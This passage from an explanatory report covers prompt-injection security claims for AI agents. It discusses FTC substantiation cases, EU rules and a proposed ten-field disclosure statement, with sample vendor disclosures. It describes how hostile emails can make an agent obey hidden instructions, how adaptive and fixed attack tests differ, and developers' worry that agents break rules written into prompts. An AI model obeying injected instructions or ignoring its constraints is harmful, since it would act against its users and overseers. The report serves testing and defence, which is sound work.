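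The allegations are unproven, but the affair showed how little most recipients of a SOC 2 report can verify. They see the auditor's conclusion but not the access logs or meeting records behind it, so a fabricated report could look exactly like an honest one. The rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions, but a customer can't tell from a single report whether they did. People noticed the repeated wording only after a leak let them compare hundreds of reports.

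AIUC-1 is less exposed to this failure because AIUC attacks the working agent, so a vendor cannot pass by filling in a template. Part of the certificate still depends on documents the vendor supplies, and a buyer who sees only the badge has to trust that the audit and the attacks took place as described.

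## What honest disclosure would require

In the United States, a seller must have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, whether or not its product carries a certificate. This rule covers security claims about AI agents, but it does not require vendors to publish the evidence, so an honest disclosure has to go further than the law.

### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. A seller who lacks that basis when making the claim breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, though later evidence may persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

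How much evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If the advertisement doesn't imply a particular kind of evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday writing its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by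 ChatGPT, and Workado took its 98.3% figure from their results on academic text.

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where it did much worse. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it mixed up the two rates, giving 53% as the tool's accuracy on general content, while the complaint gives that figure as the share of AI-written texts caught. Workado's claim was unsupported either way.

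Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order on 21 August 2025. The company must have reliable and timely evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about how well its detectors work. It must also keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected use, and any evidence that contradicts the claim. The settlement included no payment, but each violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088.

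Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to independent testing, and one also wanted the company to publish the tools' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence within a day of making a claim, but neither the April text of the order nor the final one contains that duty. Workado must therefore have the evidence but does not have to show it to customers.

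In late 2024, the FTC brought a similar case against Evolv, whose AI scanners screen people for weapons at schools and stadiums. Evolv had allegedly advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Filters for prompt injection involve the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. In the settlement, Evolv agreed not to misrepresent its tests or their results.

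A third case is closer to prompt injection, because the product failed against hackers. Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, had quoted its chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, Nomad mostly tested whether its software accepted valid messages and did not test whether it would also accept certain invalid ones. In June 2022, Nomad responded to a security audit with an update that made the software accept almost any message, and in August hackers used the flaw to drain about $186 million. Months earlier, an engineer had warned the chief executive about the lack of testing.

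Nomad settled in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). The FTC's proposed order would require an independent assessor to examine the company's security programme every two years. A vendor that tests its email agent only on ordinary mail and then advertises it as secure would repeat Nomad's mistake.

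### What the rule means for prompt injection

Suppose a vendor advertises that its email agent is "protected against prompt injection". The FTC would probably treat this as an objective claim, since testers can check it, and ask how customers would reasonably understand it. Some might take it to mean only that the agent has some protection, which the vendor could support by showing that its filter stops some attacks. Others would conclude that hostile emails do not work on the agent. The FTC expects sellers to have evidence for the reasonable interpretations of their claims, whether express or implied.

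A fixed test would probably not be enough to support the stronger reading. Expert opinion is one of the FTC's factors, and Carlini and colleagues have argued since 2019 that tests without adaptive attacks have very little value. Another factor is the possible harm, and an agent with access to someone's inbox can do a lot of harm. The cost of testing counts in the vendor's favour, but a vendor that cannot afford the tests can make a narrower claim.

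Workado's reliance on other people's test results should worry vendors that build agents on another company's model. A vendor that quotes the model developer's attack success rate, but adds its own tools and leaves out the developer's safeguards, is advertising the results of a different product.

Business customers get the same protection as consumers. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that in 2025 the FTC started more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims, and that many of the latest concern claims made to other businesses. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. A company that gives its resellers a leaflet promising protection against prompt injection could therefore be liable for what the resellers tell their customers.

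The rule's reach is uncertain. None of these cases concerned prompt injection, and all three ended in settlements, so no court decided how much evidence was enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing. The rule also covers only objective claims, so it may not apply to a vendor that vaguely describes its agent as "built on a foundation of security".

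Vendors may also try to qualify a bold claim with a warning elsewhere. In July 2026, the FTC was consulting on a draft policy about companies that steer their models' answers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a disclosure must be prominent and strong enough to counter a contrary impression from marketing. The draft is not about security, but if the FTC took the same view of security claims, a "best effort" line in the documentation would not excuse a launch page that promised safety.

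Enforcement also depends on the FTC's priorities. In December 2025, the agency set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it now considered the order unduly burdensome, according to Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But it still polices claims about AI products. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports three more final orders in August 2026.

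### European duties and their dates

The main EU laws on the security of AI agents regulate the product more than the advertising, and most of their requirements have not yet taken effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including the remote data processing that goes with them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations*. An agent that customers install as an app or a browser should fall under it, but it is less clear whether one they use only through a website does. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to submit a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Vendors could argue that a successful prompt injection doesn't count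 as a vulnerability in their product, since every language model has the underlying weakness.

The Act's requirements for the product itself start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely, document them and assess whether they comply. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products that are particularly important for security may need an outside assessment before they go on sale.

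The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance, which includes prompt injection. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. After a postponement in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that only summarises email would not.

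Vendors may find it hard to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) points out that no single international standard covers all the EU requirements that apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would also help a buyer see which attack routes a test left out.

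### Ten fields for a disclosure statement

Neither legal system gives buyers a standard account of how the vendor tested an ordinary email or browser agent. A one- or two-page statement with the following ten fields would provide one.

1. **Whether anyone has run an attack test.** The vendor answers "none", "fixed test only" or "adaptive test". Without this field, readers can mistake a list of safeguards for evidence that the safeguards work. An explicit "none" also saves outsiders from having to guess what a vendor's silence means.

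2. **Product version and settings.** These include the underlying model, the connected tools, the permissions and the safeguards that were on, and whether a new customer gets the same settings. Otherwise, customers may apply the result to a setup that nobody tested, such as an agent whose sandbox is off by default.

3. **Threat model.** The vendor describes what the attackers could write to, what they knew, whether they could revise a failed attack, and which outcomes counted as success. If the attacker was a program, the vendor also names the model behind it. This keeps readers from assuming that an "adaptive" attacker was a strong one. Google's attackers got very different results against Gemini 4 Argon depending on the model behind them.

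4. **Number of scenarios and tries.** The vendor gives raw counts, including how many scenarios had at least one success. Otherwise, readers may take "1,000 attempts" for 1,000 different attacks, or underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

5. **Results with and without safeguards.** Anthropic already publishes both for many of its tests. The comparison keeps readers from crediting a filter with resistance that comes from the model, and it warns developers who use the model without the filter. The vendor should also report how often the safeguards block legitimate work, as the Evolv case illustrates.

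6. **Who paid and who could publish.** "Independently tested" can describe a firm that the vendor chose, paid and bound to secrecy. The vendor should therefore disclose who set the scope and whether the testers could publish without its permission. It should also list how many other tests it commissioned in the past year, so that readers know whether it could have picked the best one.

7. **Known failures.** The vendor lists successful attacks from any source, what each one achieved and whether a fix has passed a retest. For an unfixed flaw, it can describe the harm and leave out the method. This prevents readers from taking one clean test for a clean record.

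8. **Guarantees and best effort.** For each protection, the vendor specifies whether ordinary software enforces it or whether it depends on a model's judgement, and which settings would remove it. Buyers could otherwise mistake a filter for an enforced limit. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who work on agents. Developers typically wrote the rules for their agents into prompts, and eight of the 35 worried that the agents would break them. One concluded that such constraints "are not really constraints".

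9. **Test date and retest date.** The vendor gives the date of the last test, the latest date for the next one, and the changes that would bring it forward, such as a new model or tool. Readers can then see when a result has expired.

10. **How to report flaws.** The vendor provides a contact, a deadline for its reply, and the conditions under which researchers may test the product and publish what they find. If reporting a flaw is difficult or legally risky, a lack of reports says little about security. The FTC's complaint against Nomad also faulted the company for having no clear process for handling such reports.

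Several of these fields have precedents. The AI Agent Index records whether developers publish safety tests and accept vulnerability reports, and some system cards contain detailed attack results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to pass reports on to every affected company. The last column of the table contains inferences from cases where a missing detail misled people or could have.

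| Field | Existing precedent | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attack test | AI Agent Index | Separate answers for fixed and adaptive tests |
| Version and settings | System cards, mainly for models | Connected tools and default settings |
| Threat model | Carlini and colleagues' testing guide | The model behind an automated attacker |
| Scenarios and tries | Anthropic's system cards | Raw counts in every statement |
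| With and without safeguards | Anthropic's system cards | False alarms next to each result |
| Who paid and could publish | AI Agent Index, for outside testing | Publication rights and the number of unpublished tests |
| Known failures | Longpre and colleagues' flaw reports | A list in the vendor's own statement |
| Guarantees and best effort | None of these | The whole field |
| Retest date | AIUC-1's quarterly tests | A public expiry date |
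| Reporting flaws | Longpre and colleagues; AI Agent Index | A deadline for the vendor's reply |

### One launch claim, rewritten twice

Suppose a start-up launches an email agent with the sentence "Multiple layers of advanced security protect our agent against prompt injection." If nobody has attacked the agent, an honest version might read:

> We have not tested whether instructions hidden in an email can take control of this agent, and we know of nobody else who has. A filter looks for such instructions, but we do not know how many it misses. With the default settings of version 1.4, the agent cannot send or delete email, and its window cannot load outside images or show links. Ordinary software enforces these limits, and our security page explains how to check them. The limits do not stop a hostile email from making a summary false, and connecting other tools may remove them. We will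 finish our first attack test by 1 March 2027. You may test your own account and publish any flaw 90 days after reporting it to us.

This statement is more useful than the original sentence, even though the vendor has no test results. A buyer learns that the agent cannot forward a password reset message under the default settings, and that its summaries may be unreliable.

Now suppose that the start-up has run a fixed test and the agent passed:

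> In November 2026, our staff sent 100 hostile emails from a public list to version 1.4 of this agent, ten times each, with the default settings. The agent obeyed none of them with our filter on, and obeyed four of them at least once with it off. The filter also blocked 12 of 1,000 ordinary emails. We did not revise the hostile emails after they failed, so this test does not show what would happen if someone designed an attack for this agent. We know of one way to make the agent leave a message out of a summary, and we have not fixed it. We can't guarantee that the filter will stop every attack. Ordinary software prevents the agent from sending or deleting email unless you connect other tools. We did not pay for an outside test. We will test again by 1 February 2027, or before we change the model. You may test your own account, and publish any flaw 90 days after reporting it to us.

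In the invented numbers, only four of the 100 emails ever worked on the unprotected agent, so only those four tested the filter. The filter stopped all four, and the formula for clean results gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, on the share of such attacks that it misses. The result is consistent with a good filter, but also with one that misses half of the attacks that would succeed without it. The vendor may not have noticed this, and nobody outside the company could have worked it out if the vendor had published only "0 successes in 1,000 attempts".

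Neither version fits in a headline, so the launch page could carry a short label, such as "Not yet tested against attacks" or "Tested against known attacks only", with a link to the full statement. The label should be as prominent as the security claim, because few customers will look for a qualification in the documentation.

### Objections to disclosure

Most of the fields in the statement would help attackers very little, though vendors may argue otherwise. An attacker who learns that a test had 100 scenarios, or that 4% of them succeeded, still has to find an attack that works. The statement leaves out the working attacks, which would be much more useful to a criminal. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence that fails once outsiders know its general design was already weak.

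This reply is incomplete, because a published success rate can show criminals which product is easiest to attack. Even a vague description of an unfixed flaw narrows their search. In ordinary software, researchers often wait to publish until the vendor has released a fix. That works less well for prompt injection, since a vendor may never be able to fix a flaw completely. Attacks also carry over between products, so one vendor's full report could endanger another vendor's customers. Longpre and colleagues propose passing flaw reports on to every affected company, which would help, but somebody would still have to decide when to tell the public.

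Buyers can keep candid vendors from looking worse than silent ones by treating silence as bad news. Suppose four vendors know that attacks on their agents succeed 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If all four stay silent, a buyer who knows only the average will assume 18% for each, so the vendors at 2% and 10% gain by publishing. Once they do, the average for the two silent vendors is 30%, so the vendor at 20% publishes too, and the buyer can infer that the last one is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

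Unravelling happens only if buyers notice who is silent, vendors know their own rates and the published rates are comparable. None of these conditions holds reliably for AI agents. Comparability is the hardest to achieve, because a vendor can lower its rate by hiring a weaker attacker. An expert would notice this in the threat model field, but most customers would compare only the percentages. Large buyers could help by requiring the same statement from every bidder and paying for one team to attack all the finalists, though someone who signs up for an agent with a credit card cannot do this.

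Small firms that say they cannot afford testing can still complete most of the statement. They can write "none" in the first field, and an engineer can check an enforced limit without a red team. Simple adaptive tests may not need much computing power, since Nasr and colleagues' search attack often succeeded after few queries.

Skilled testers are harder to get than computing power. Lee and colleagues found that even the IBM developers lacked reliable ways to judge whether their protections worked, and hesitated over protections that conflicted with their schedules. IBM is very large, so the study is only indirect evidence about start-ups, but start-ups probably find testing harder. A small firm that honestly answers "none" could therefore lose sales to a bigger rival with a weaker product and a larger testing budget. Public funding for shared tests would reduce this disadvantage but not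 remove it, because vendors would still have to pay for repairs.

Finally, test results go out of date. Vendors can partly address this by dating each result and withdrawing it when it expires. In the US, an FTC order already requires something similar of Workado, whose evidence must be timely whenever it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets the order as requiring a new test each time. The order does not quite require that, but an old test of a product that has since changed would be hard to defend as timely.

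Vendors cannot run a full attack test on every release. Claude Code, for example, went through many versions in the months after Trajectory Labs tested it. A vendor could run full retests only when the model, tools, permissions or safeguards change, and rerun its old attacks on other releases. It might still miss a small change that opens a new route for attackers.

A result can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed. Gray Swan's July figure for attacks on Claude Opus 5 became outdated once the firm trained a stronger attacker. A customer who read that figure in August would have seen a recent date, the right model and an accurate count, but would still have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do.
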